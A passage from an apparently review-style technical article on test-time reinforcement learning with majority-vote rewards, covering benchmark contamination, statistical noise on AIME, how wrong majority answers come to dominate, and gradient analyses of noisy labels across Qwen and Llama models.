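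Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also do well on these benchmarks because the questions were in its original training data. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. So large a difference is hard to explain unless many of the problems were in the Qwen model's training data.

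Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiments with uninformative rewards. Random rewards and wrong majority answers again raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score but left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's about the same or lowered it. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If a model has memorised a solution, training may help it recall that solution without improving its ability to solve new problems.

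*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for a mechanism inside Qwen models and links particular layers to recalling memorised answers. But it treats any question that went from wrong to right during training as one the model had already seen. This assumes much of what the experiment needs to show, because a model could also improve on a question by learning to finish its answer.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that the problems used for reinforcement learning in its experiments do not appear in the training sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. This does not resolve the concern about TTRL, which is that the model may already have seen the test questions it trains on.

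A model that can complete a problem's text may also still not know the answer. A better check uses questions written after the model's training data ended. Shao and colleagues compared AIME 2024 with AIME 2025, which postdates the training data of all their models. On the 2024 exam, rewards for formatting, rewards for wrong answers and random rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 10 points, while rewards based on the true answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, rewards based on the true answers had a clear advantage, and the results of all the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

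The drop fits the contamination explanation, but the 2025 results are also noisy. A gain of 4.5 points equals less than one and a half questions.

### Scores on thirty questions

Each of the 30 AIME questions is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 4.6% to 10.0% is equivalent to answering three questions correctly instead of about one and a half. Mistral-Nemo's fall from 0.8% to zero is even less meaningful, because with 16 responses to each question, 0.8% is four correct responses out of 480.

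The 27.3-point rise for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, equivalent to eight questions, is much harder to dismiss. If, for example, nine questions improved and one got worse, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. An average does not show which questions improved, and it can rise even when the model loses the right answer to some of them.

Sampling more responses makes the score on these thirty questions more precise, but it does little to improve an estimate of the model's score on other questions. If the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, a score of 40% on 30 questions estimates its score on similar questions with a standard error of about 9 points. For a score of 80% on the 500 questions of MATH-500, the standard error is under 2 points.

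The scores suggest that the models became very consistent. A model that gives the same answer every time to each of the 30 AIME questions must score a multiple of 1/30. Seven of the 12 final AIME scores that Zuo and colleagues report are such multiples (0, 3.3, 3.3, 10.0, 13.3, 23.3 and 46.7%), but none of the 12 starting scores are. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' observation that rollouts for a question come to agree.

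Greater consistency can raise pass@1 without allowing the model to solve any new questions. Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on AIME 2024 from 7.7% to 15.8% when the model sampled its responses. With greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, it scored 20.0% both before and after training. Training had made its sampled answers more like its greedy answers, which were no better overall than before.

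*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) warns that inconsistent claims and methodological shortcuts are common in research on reasoning models. For test-time training, comparing several complete runs would be more informative than sampling more responses from one trained model, because Zuo and colleagues found that a run on AIME 2024 could fail if the temperature or batch size was unsuitable.

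### Other models, newer questions and other subjects

Zuo and colleagues' results for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models are the best evidence that TTRL works on models other than Qwen. Six of the seven models gained 5 to 18 points on MATH-500. The seventh, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, already scored 89.6% and had little room to improve.

Shao and colleagues' replication was less favourable. They ran TTRL on ten models for up to 100 steps and found consistent gains on the four Qwen models. With few exceptions, the Llama and OLMo models did not improve. *Mirage or Method?* links such conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task.

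Differences in testing may also have contributed. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 48.6% on MATH-500 in Zuo and colleagues' tests and 36.8% in Shao and colleagues'. This gap of about 12 points is nearly as large as the 15-point gain that Zuo and colleagues report for the model. Wilson and colleagues' 2026 training runs don't resolve this because they used only Qwen3-4B-Base, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

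The evidence on newer questions is also mixed. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without labels on the 12,000 training problems of MATH, the dataset that includes MATH-500. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC roughly doubled, and training on true answers produced a similar gain on each exam. Shao and colleagues used the same model with different training problems and fixed labels, and found that training on true answers worked clearly better on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only thirty questions, so neither result is conclusive.

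Both experiments trained on other problems before testing on AIME 2025, so they measure what the model learned in general rather than what it gained by adapting to the exam. Shafayat and colleagues mostly saw similar patterns with Qwen3-14B-Base. AIME 2025 is a weaker test of how that model handles unseen questions, because Alibaba released Qwen3 more than two months after the exam.

Outside mathematics, the main evidence is still the GPQA results, which are mixed, and better formatting may explain part of the larger gains. Lyu's results make this more likely, although the models in that comparison were trained with true answers. Rescoring the stored GPQA responses with a program that also accepts answers written outside the answer box would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

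## What happens to a question when the wrong answer wins the vote

When a wrong answer wins the vote, the update makes that answer more common in the next round of rollouts. Whether a later vote can correct the mistake depends partly on why the wrong answer won.

### Two causes of a wrong label

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes of a wrong answer winning the vote. The first, which they call population-majority bias, is that the model's most probable answer is wrong, and this would remain a problem even with unlimited rollouts. The second, which they call finite-rollout variation, is a form of sampling error in which a limited number of rollouts happens to favour an answer other than the most probable one.

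Their analysis assumes a question with two possible answers and an odd number of votes, m. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the vote misses the most probable answer. The probability of a wrong label is then

U = B + (1 − 2B) × V

If the most probable answer is right, U equals V, and only sampling error can make the vote choose a wrong answer. If the most probable answer is wrong, U equals 1 − V, and sampling error helps, because a vote that doesn't choose the wrong answer must choose the right one.

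V falls quickly as the number of votes grows. If ρ is the probability that a single rollout is right, and γ is the distance between ρ and 1/2, then

V ≤ exp(−2mγ²)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value. With γ = 0.1, the chance of a wrong label is:

| Votes | Right answer has probability 0.6 | Right answer has probability 0.4 |
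|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 65 | at most 27% | at least 73% |
| 257 | at most 0.6% | at least 99.4% |

The bound is loose, and an exact calculation for 65 votes gives about 5% and 95%. Extra votes make the label more likely to be the answer the model favours, whether that answer is right or wrong.

The votes alone aren't enough to tell which case applies. The expected result of 65 votes is 39 to 26 in both columns of the table, and only someone who knows the answer can say whether the 39 are right. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias generally can't be identified without outside information. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, is therefore meant to limit only the harm from sampling error.

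Another experiment compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC. With more rollouts, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fluctuated less and the model improved more steadily, as the analysis predicts for sampling error.

Let α be the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong. If every question has a gap of at least γ, the average rate of wrong labels with m votes per question is within exp(−2mγ²) of α. Label accuracy therefore approaches 1 − α as the number of votes increases, and more votes cannot reliably raise it above that level unless the model changes.

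Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the trained model's error that includes the same α, which doesn't shrink with more training questions. Their proof is for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and not for GRPO. The limit allows for serious damage from wrong labels but doesn't show that the damage occurs.

### Questions with many possible answers

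Most mathematics questions have far more than two possible answers, so the model's most probable answer may have a probability well below one half.

Wang and colleagues' bound doesn't cover this case, but Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the lead over each rival. If a rival's probability is lower than the favourite's by Δ, the chance that it gets at least as many votes is no more than

exp(−mΔ²/2)

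The chance of missing the favourite is at most the sum of these terms over all rivals. With two answers, Δ equals 2γ and the expression reduces to the earlier one.

The most likely answer's lead over its nearest rival therefore matters more than how far its probability is from one half, and that lead can be small. In the earlier example, where the right answer has probability 0.30 and a rival has 0.25, it takes roughly 1,200 votes to reduce the chance that the rival outvotes the right answer to 1%, while TTRL uses 64.

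When the model's most likely answer is wrong, sampling error can still make the vote choose the right one. This happens less often when there are many answers, because the vote may choose another wrong answer. At the start of Zuo and colleagues' run on AIME 2024, the leading answer averaged only 16.6% of the rollouts, so sampling error and a wrong most likely answer were probably both common causes of wrong labels. The label accuracy of 37% doesn't show how much each contributed.

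### How one answer takes over

He and colleagues derive what happens to the majority answer during training. As in their analysis of confidence rewards, a penalty of strength β discourages drift. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

With a majority-vote reward, every response that ends in the majority answer gets the factor e^(1/β), and every other response gets the factor 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new probability is

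new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, p / (1 − p). In terms of odds, the formula is simply

new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

With β = 1, each ideal step multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Suppose a wrong answer starts with probability 0.40, the right answer has 0.30, and various other wrong answers share the remaining 0.30:

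| Ideal steps | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Expected right responses in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.3 |

The probability of the right answer shrinks in the same proportion as the probabilities of the other minority answers. After five steps, about 73% of groups of 64 rollouts would contain no right response.

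He and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, repeating this process takes the majority answer's probability to 1. In the ideal case, each step eventually multiplies the remaining gap by e^(−1/β), which is about 0.37 when β = 1. The final model gives only responses that end in the original majority answer, and their relative probabilities are the same as before training. The proof does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct, so it also describes how voting makes a model consistently give a right answer that started with a modest lead.

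A real gradient step moves the model only part of the way to the ideal policy. If it covers a tenth of the distance, the first update raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.40 to about 0.42 instead of 0.64. The wrong answer still comes to dominate, but only after many more updates.

The penalty in this derivation measures drift from the current model, so it restarts at every step. GRPO's standard penalty measures drift from a fixed copy of the original model. With that version, β = 1 and an unchanging majority, the majority answer's share would stop at 0.64, the result of a single ideal step. A weaker penalty gives little protection even with a fixed copy. With β = 0.1, one ideal step multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a share of 0.40 to more than 0.999.

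### When the majority can change

The theorem assumes that every vote produces the same answer as the first one. It also assumes that every update moves the policy at least some minimum fraction of the way to the ideal policy.

He and colleagues argue that the majority answer will be stable if there are enough rollouts, because a large sample reliably finds the most probable answer and each update then increases its lead. They tested this on four MATH-500 questions, training on each one separately with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer did not change on any of the four questions, and its share of responses rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps.

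For one of these questions, the share rose from 12.7% to 39.4% over the first ten steps. The odds rose by about 18% per update, compared with 172% for an ideal step with β = 1.

A sample of 1,024 rollouts is 16 times as large as TTRL's, so the majority is much less likely to change. With fewer rollouts, either answer can win a close vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the right one has probability 0.48. With 65 rollouts, it will win about 37% of votes. If each update raises the winner's probability by 5 percentage points, a win moves the right answer to 0.53 and gives it about a 69% chance of winning the next vote. A loss moves it to 0.43 and reduces that chance to 13%.

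Sampling error can therefore let the right answer win the vote on a question where the model slightly favours the wrong one. Using 257 rollouts in this example would reduce the right answer's chance of winning the first vote from 37% to 26%. Small samples help only on such questions, because the same noise can make the model abandon a right answer that has a narrow lead.

The theorem's assumptions can also fail because it treats each question in isolation, while a model usually trains on many questions at once. The model uses the same weights for all of them, so an update for one question can raise or lower the probability of an answer to another.

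The assumption of steady progress also fails once every rollout for a question gives the same answer, because the question then provides no training signal. Further training on that question alone cannot change the answer.

In another experiment, He and colleagues kept the majority from changing. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, voted once, and kept those rewards fixed through 1,024 small updates. The average majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, as the derivation predicts for a fixed reward, but accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. The theorem doesn't explain this loss because it covers only questions in the training set.

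### Training on one question at a time

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 questions, restarting from the original model each time. Each run lasted 100 passes with eight rollouts per pass. The reward was whole-response entropy, one of the confidence rewards, so the experiment tests sharpening in general rather than majority voting.

After training, the model's greedy answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 questions and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, correctness didn't change, but the model became more confident in its answer.

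The three changes depended on which rollouts earned the highest reward. On the two questions that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward rollout was usually right. On the question that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong.

These changes are compatible with sharpening, because the reward may favour a different answer from the greedy one. Choosing the most likely token at each step can produce an answer that only a minority of sampled responses reach. Majority voting could likewise improve on a greedy answer, provided the right answer was already the most common one among the sampled responses.

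Such changes happened in 3 of the 25 questions (12%), but with a sample this small, the true rate for similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Wang and colleagues observed the same kind of sharpening when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with majority-vote labels on all 30 questions of AIME 2025. The average share of rollouts giving the majority answer rose almost to 1, while label accuracy stayed close to zero. The average accuracy of single responses fell from 0.8% to zero. The model had very little accuracy to lose, but its growing agreement was not a sign of improvement.

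### Where wrong majorities do the most damage

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, report that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty across MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. To counter this, they give more votes to responses that pass a check by a computer program.

Zuo and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this pattern. The first votes were wrong on about 34% of MATH-500 questions and 63% of AIME 2024 questions, though possibly at different sampling temperatures.

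A higher share of wrong majorities doesn't necessarily mean that training destroys more right answers. If a model almost never solves a question, reinforcing a wrong answer can lower its accuracy on that question only slightly. Accuracy can fall most on questions where the right answer is common but a wrong one is slightly more common, or wins because of sampling error. An easier benchmark can contain many such questions even if most of its majorities are right.

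*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) looked for these losses by tracking individual questions through the training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. Its main result is that 21.6% of questions "degraded" and only 0.7% were newly "learned", a ratio of 31 to 1.

### What counts as degraded or learned

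The ratio depends heavily on how Lin and colleagues define the two categories. For each question, they average the share of correct responses over the first three checkpoints (saved points in training) to get the starting value, and over the last five to get the final value.

| Category | Starting value | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | 0.7 or more | 0.6 or more |
| Degraded | 0.5 or more | More than 0.2 below the start |
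| Learned | Under 0.15 | 0.5 or more |
| Marginal degraded | 0.15 to under 0.7 | More than 0.15 below the start |
| Marginal stable | 0.15 to under 0.7 | No more than 0.15 below the start |
| Always wrong | Under 0.15 | Under 0.5 |

"Learned" is a much stricter category than "degraded". A question counts as degraded if its share of correct responses falls from 0.75 to 0.50, although half the responses are still right. A question that rises from 0.20 to 0.95 doesn't count as learned, because it started above 0.15. It is classed as "marginal stable", which Lin and colleagues describe as showing no significant change. A question that rises from 0.10 to 0.45 stays in "always wrong".

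Lin and colleagues call the categories mutually exclusive, but the published conditions overlap. A question that goes from 0.90 to 0.65 meets the conditions for both "stable always right" and "degraded", and one that goes from 0.75 to 0.58 fits no category.

The "learned" category misses most of Qwen3-4B's improvement. TTRL raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy from 52.9% to 89.1%, yet only 0.4% of the questions counted as learned. Most of the improvement must have come on questions that started above 0.15, or so early that the starting average already included it. The 31-to-1 ratio therefore doesn't compare losses with gains of the same size.

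### Large differences between models

The results for MATH-500 also differ greatly between the three models:

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Stable always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 74.4% |

From Lin and colleagues' detailed results, the 21.6% appears to be a share of all 1,590 pairings of the three models with the 530 questions in MATH-500 and AIME 2025, although the paper describes it as a share of the questions that were solvable at the start. About 343 of these cases degraded and 11 were learned. The Llama model's results on MATH-500 account for 269 of the degraded cases, or nearly four-fifths. Excluding all of that model's MATH-500 results, about 7% of cases degraded and 1% were learned.

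The Llama results on MATH-500 are also hard to reconcile with the model's overall score. On the degraded questions, which made up 53.8% of the set, the share of correct responses fell by an average of 0.63. That should lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, and hardly any questions improved enough to compensate. Yet Lin and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Even if every question had started with the highest accuracy its category allows, the final accuracy could not have been much above 31%.

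One possible explanation is that the model collapsed late in training and the overall score came from an earlier checkpoint or another run. Lin and colleagues trained for 30 passes on MATH-500, three times as many as Zuo and colleagues did. But they describe overall accuracy as stable or slightly improving while the answers to these questions got worse, which doesn't fit a late collapse.

Other results for the same model and benchmark are more favourable. Wang and colleagues report a final accuracy of 57.4% with plain TTRL, and Liao and colleagues report 61.6%. Wang and colleagues also found that, after training, the Llama model still solved about 90% of the questions its first majority votes had answered correctly, along with some others. About 95% of the questions that Lin and colleagues classed as either degraded or stable had degraded.

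The two percentages measure different things, since one tracks the questions the model solves and the other tracks the share of correct responses. Wang and colleagues also don't specify whether their figure comes from plain voting or from PC-Dr.DPO. Still, losses of about 10% and about 95% are too far apart for either to be a safe estimate of what normally happens to this model.

The other results better support the moderate claim that a model can get much worse at some questions during a run that improves its average accuracy, even if the 31 to 1 ratio exaggerates the imbalance. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct degraded on 69 questions, newly learned three and stayed reliably right on 315, while its overall accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.0%.

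The losses were smaller on harder benchmarks. The Llama model degraded on 12.0% of AMC questions and learned 1.2%. On AIME 2024, it degraded on one question and learned one. It got almost all of the AIME 2025 questions wrong throughout, so it had very few correct answers to lose.

### The period when the right answer can still win

Lin and colleagues argue that the right answer can recover only for a short time, which they call the correct-answer extinction window. Early in training, the right answer and a plausible wrong one compete for the majority. Each time the wrong answer wins, the model becomes more likely to give it, until it wins every vote.

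Lin and colleagues follow this process without an answer key by measuring the flip rate. For a single question, this is the fraction of recent steps at which the majority answer changed. If six successive votes choose 12, 15, 12, 12, 15 and 15, the answer changes at three of the five steps, so the flip rate is 0.6. They use a five-step history and treat a flip rate above 0.3 as a sign that answers are still competing. For a batch, the flip rate is the share of questions whose majority answer changed since the previous step.

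In the experiments, the flip rate usually peaked early, then fell as more rollouts gave the same answer. Differences in accuracy between the models became visible only after that fall. In the Llama model's MATH-500 run, right answers made up 41.1% of responses while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had dropped. This run's results conflict with the overall score, so these figures may not be typical.

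The length of the window varied with difficulty. Lin and colleagues put it at about the first third of training on MATH-500 and less on the two AIME exams. Across three benchmarks, early in training, the wrong answer had less than half the votes on roughly 30% of the degraded questions and a majority on the other 70%. Since the degraded questions started with at least half their responses right, the wrong answer must have gained its majority quickly on most of them.

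In all nine combinations of model and benchmark that they examined, the right answer won far fewer votes late in training than early on. Some decline is expected, because degraded questions are by definition those on which right responses became rarer. The timing is more informative, because the definition doesn't require the decline to come early.

The flip rate can indicate whether the majority answer is still changing, but not whether the answer that wins will be right. A falling rate alone is not a warning of harm, because the rate also falls when the model settles on the right answer. On a question with one dominant wrong answer, the rate is low from the start. Lin and colleagues use the flip rate in TTRL-Guard, which reduces or skips updates on questions that seem to be at risk.

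They report that degraded questions rarely recovered. The evidence supports this better than their claim that the damage is irreversible. Once a wrong answer has nearly all the probability, votes on that question can hardly restore the right one, but updates on other questions still might.

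## Why wrong votes can still improve the model

Training only on a question with a wrong majority answer would make that answer more common with each update. Yet TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority votes on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 of the 500 questions. Sampling error and better formatting could explain some of these changes.

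Wilson and colleagues propose another explanation. Training adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and applies the sum to one set of weights. A wrong label therefore matters only to the extent that it pushes the weights in the same direction as wrong labels on other questions.

### How much a question affects its own answer

Wilson and colleagues compared how much a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question with how much the whole batch update changed it. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, the question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change on two Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share was 0.83% with 64 questions. With 8 questions in a batch, it was between 3% and 30%, depending on the model.

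The percentages are small partly because the measure of change grows with the square of the step size. In a related test, a step one-tenth as long produced about one-hundredth of the measured change. Taking square roots turns the range of 0.09% to 0.83% into about 3% to 9%. The rest of the batch still dominates, but a question influences its own answer more than one would expect from a figure under 1%.

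In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had both right and wrong responses and a wrong majority answer. By a first-order estimate, which holds for a very small step, the majority-vote update would still make right responses more likely on 82% of them. Nearly all of this help came from other questions. Their gradients added 0.075 to the cosine between the batch update and the direction that would most help the question, compared with 0.074 when every label was correct. (The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.)

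### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G_gold be the batch update computed from the true answers and G_vote the one computed from majority votes on the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) × G_gold + E

Here E is perpendicular to G_gold. The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold. The cosine between the two updates is

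cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

Shrinkage alone acts much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection sends the weights somewhere else. How large R becomes depends on how the errors from different questions add up. If 100 error vectors of equal length are all perpendicular to one another, their sum is only 10 times as long as one of them. If they all point the same way, it is 100 times as long. The coherence ρ of a set of vectors measures where it lies between these cases, and for vectors of equal length it is the average cosine over all pairs. The formula for misdirection is

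R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong majority answer. For one question, the error has typical length s_e and the gold gradient has typical length s_g. The coherence of the errors is ρ_e, and that of the gold gradients is ρ_g.

Suppose half the labels are wrong, the gold coherence is 0.022, the two lengths are equal and there is no shrinkage. With 256 questions and incoherent errors (ρ_e = 0), the denominator is 1 + 255 × 0.022 = 6.61. R² is then 0.5 / 6.61, or 0.076, and the cosine is 0.96. The same calculation for other cases gives these cosines:

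| Questions in the batch | Incoherent errors (ρ_e = 0) | Coherent errors (ρ_e = 0.045) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Larger batches average out incoherent errors because the gold gradients share a direction and these errors don't. Coherent errors grow as fast as the gold signal, so larger batches don't reduce them relative to it.

With incoherent errors, even 90% wrong labels would give a cosine of 0.94 at 256 questions. But this depends heavily on assuming no shrinkage. If the votes delivered only a tenth of the gold update, the misdirection in the example with half the labels wrong would lower the cosine from 0.96 to 0.34. The formula doesn't predict this fraction, β, so the argument depends on measuring it.

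It also doesn't contradict the upper limit on error that Wang and colleagues derived, which wrong majorities raise no matter how many questions the model trains on. That limit has to cover the worst case, including errors that all point in the same direction.

### Comparing the two updates

To measure the updates, Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question and computed the gradient of each response's log-probability. A full gradient has billions of entries, so they compressed each one to 65,536 numbers with a sketch, a random projection that nearly preserves the angles between vectors. An update is the sum of these gradients, each weighted by its response's advantage, so they could compute the update for any reward from the same stored responses. The resulting cosines were within 0.004 of exact calculations.

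Even two gold updates from separate sets of questions don't point in quite the same direction, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves and measured three cosines across the halves: X between a majority-vote update and a gold update, Y between two gold updates, and Z between two majority-vote updates. The corrected cosine is

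c = X / √(Y × Z)

The value c estimates what the cosine between the two kinds of update would be with unlimited questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, X is 0.399, Y is 0.438 and Z is 0.362, so c is about 1.00 (the reported value, from unrounded data, is 1.013). A true cosine can't exceed 1, but sampling error can push the estimate above it.

| Model | Gold with gold (Y) | Vote with gold (X) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
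|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

The corrected cosine is 1 within error on all five models. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The intervals for the Llama models are wide enough to allow a true angle of about 20 degrees.

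The errors also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, as the argument requires. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the average cosine between gold gradients was 0.022 for questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 for questions where it was wrong. The average cosines between errors were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for random rewards. The direction that gold gradients share outweighs their question-specific parts only when the batch is large enough. Wilson and colleagues estimate this threshold at 37 to 66 questions for three of the models, which is more than the 30 questions in the AIME 2024 benchmark.

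### Questions with no right response

These comparisons leave out questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong, because gold rewards then produce no gradient. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 questions. The vote also produces no gradient when every response is right, but when every response is wrong, it can still reward one of the wrong answers.

When Wilson and colleagues put these questions back, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75, while the corrected cosine was 0.985, still within error of 1. The majority-vote update also became much longer, and by their figures its component along the gold update grew from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the gold update's length. Rewarding wrong answers to the added questions, which had no correct response to reward, therefore moved the weights further in the gold direction.

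The shared direction must therefore include something other than the answers to particular questions. It may include a tendency to finish with a readable answer. A third of the model's first responses had no readable answer, and both kinds of reward give those responses 0. Wilson and colleagues' controls don't include a reward for readable answers alone, so the measurements can't separate the effect of better formatting from that of better reasoning.

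### Random errors and errors with a common cause

They did test how the structure of the errors affects the update, by deliberately corrupting gold rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they flipped the rewards of randomly chosen responses. In the other, they flipped about the same number by a rule, marking the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses right. The corrected cosines with the gold update were:

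| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The length rule favours short responses on every question, so its errors add up, and at 30% the update points slightly away from the gold one. Random flips shorten the update but don't change its direction. If each reward flips with probability ε, the average update is (1 − 2ε) × G_gold, which at 30% is two-fifths of its full length. Wilson and colleagues gave no interval for the value of 1.036 because it was too noisy.

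Other rewards fell short by smaller amounts. Rewarding agreement with one randomly chosen response gave a corrected cosine of 0.961. A trained reward model, which scores responses by learned preferences, gave 0.982. Intuitor, the self-certainty reward, gave 0.902, or 0.969 after a correction for response length. Wilson and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to preferences that apply on every question, such as one for confident responses. Intuitor's corrected value was only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

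A cosine of 0.969 corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees, roughly the angle between a single majority-vote update and the gold update late in the training run. But a larger batch reduces the angle for majority voting and not for Intuitor.

The coherence of the errors alone doesn't predict how much they damage the update. The reward model's errors were at least as coherent as those of the length rule (0.054 compared with 0.042 to 0.048), but its update stayed far closer to the gold update. Part of its shared error may lie along the gold direction, where it changes only the size of the update.

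### Training with noisy labels

Wilson and colleagues measured gradients under the flipped rewards but didn't train a model on them. Results from other researchers who ran such training show that preserving the average direction doesn't guarantee the same accuracy. In an experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions reduced Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score from 75.9% to 72.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found large differences between models. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted, while a Llama model got worse at 50% and above.

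Structured errors can do much more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted systematic errors in the checking program for a fairly simple task and found that the overall error rate did not predict the outcome well. In an arithmetic example in *Checking the Checkers*, a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the trigger "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. This is an extreme case of coherent error, because a model can learn to produce such a trigger on any question.

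Wrong majority labels differ from most random label noise because the model itself produces them. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates "active" wrong labels, which some rollouts match, from "inactive" ones, which none match. An inactive label gives every rollout a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from that question. Wrong majority labels are always active, so they reinforce a wrong answer.

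This may explain some of the tolerance for wrong labels in earlier experiments. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) changed answers by small random amounts and still got good results with 60% of labels wrong. With 90% wrong, the results were worse than from training on a single correctly labelled question. A model would rarely give most of those altered answers, so many of the wrong labels probably had no effect on training.

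*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a model's own wrong answers as labels, which is the closest match to majority-vote errors. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Five modified training algorithms did no better than GRPO, and on AIME the runs with noisy labels showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. The labels didn't change with the model, so the experiment doesn't directly test fresh majority votes. But it does show that errors of this kind can do harm over hundreds of steps, whereas Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted 26 steps.

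### Training on fresh questions

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each reward, always from the same starting point. At each step, every run used the same batch of 256 questions, drawn from a collection of 29,000 problems that was large enough that no question had to appear twice.

To check whether the vote and gold updates diverged during training, they compared the original model with the model after 20 steps of majority-vote training, using the same 256 questions. Among questions with both right and wrong responses, the share with a wrong majority rose from 33% to 49%. But the cosine between the vote and gold updates also rose, from 0.90 to 0.97. Shrinkage stayed at 2%, and misdirection fell from 0.48 to 0.24. Step 10 was an exception that they couldn't explain. Even the cosine between two gold updates was only 0.27 there, instead of about 0.65.

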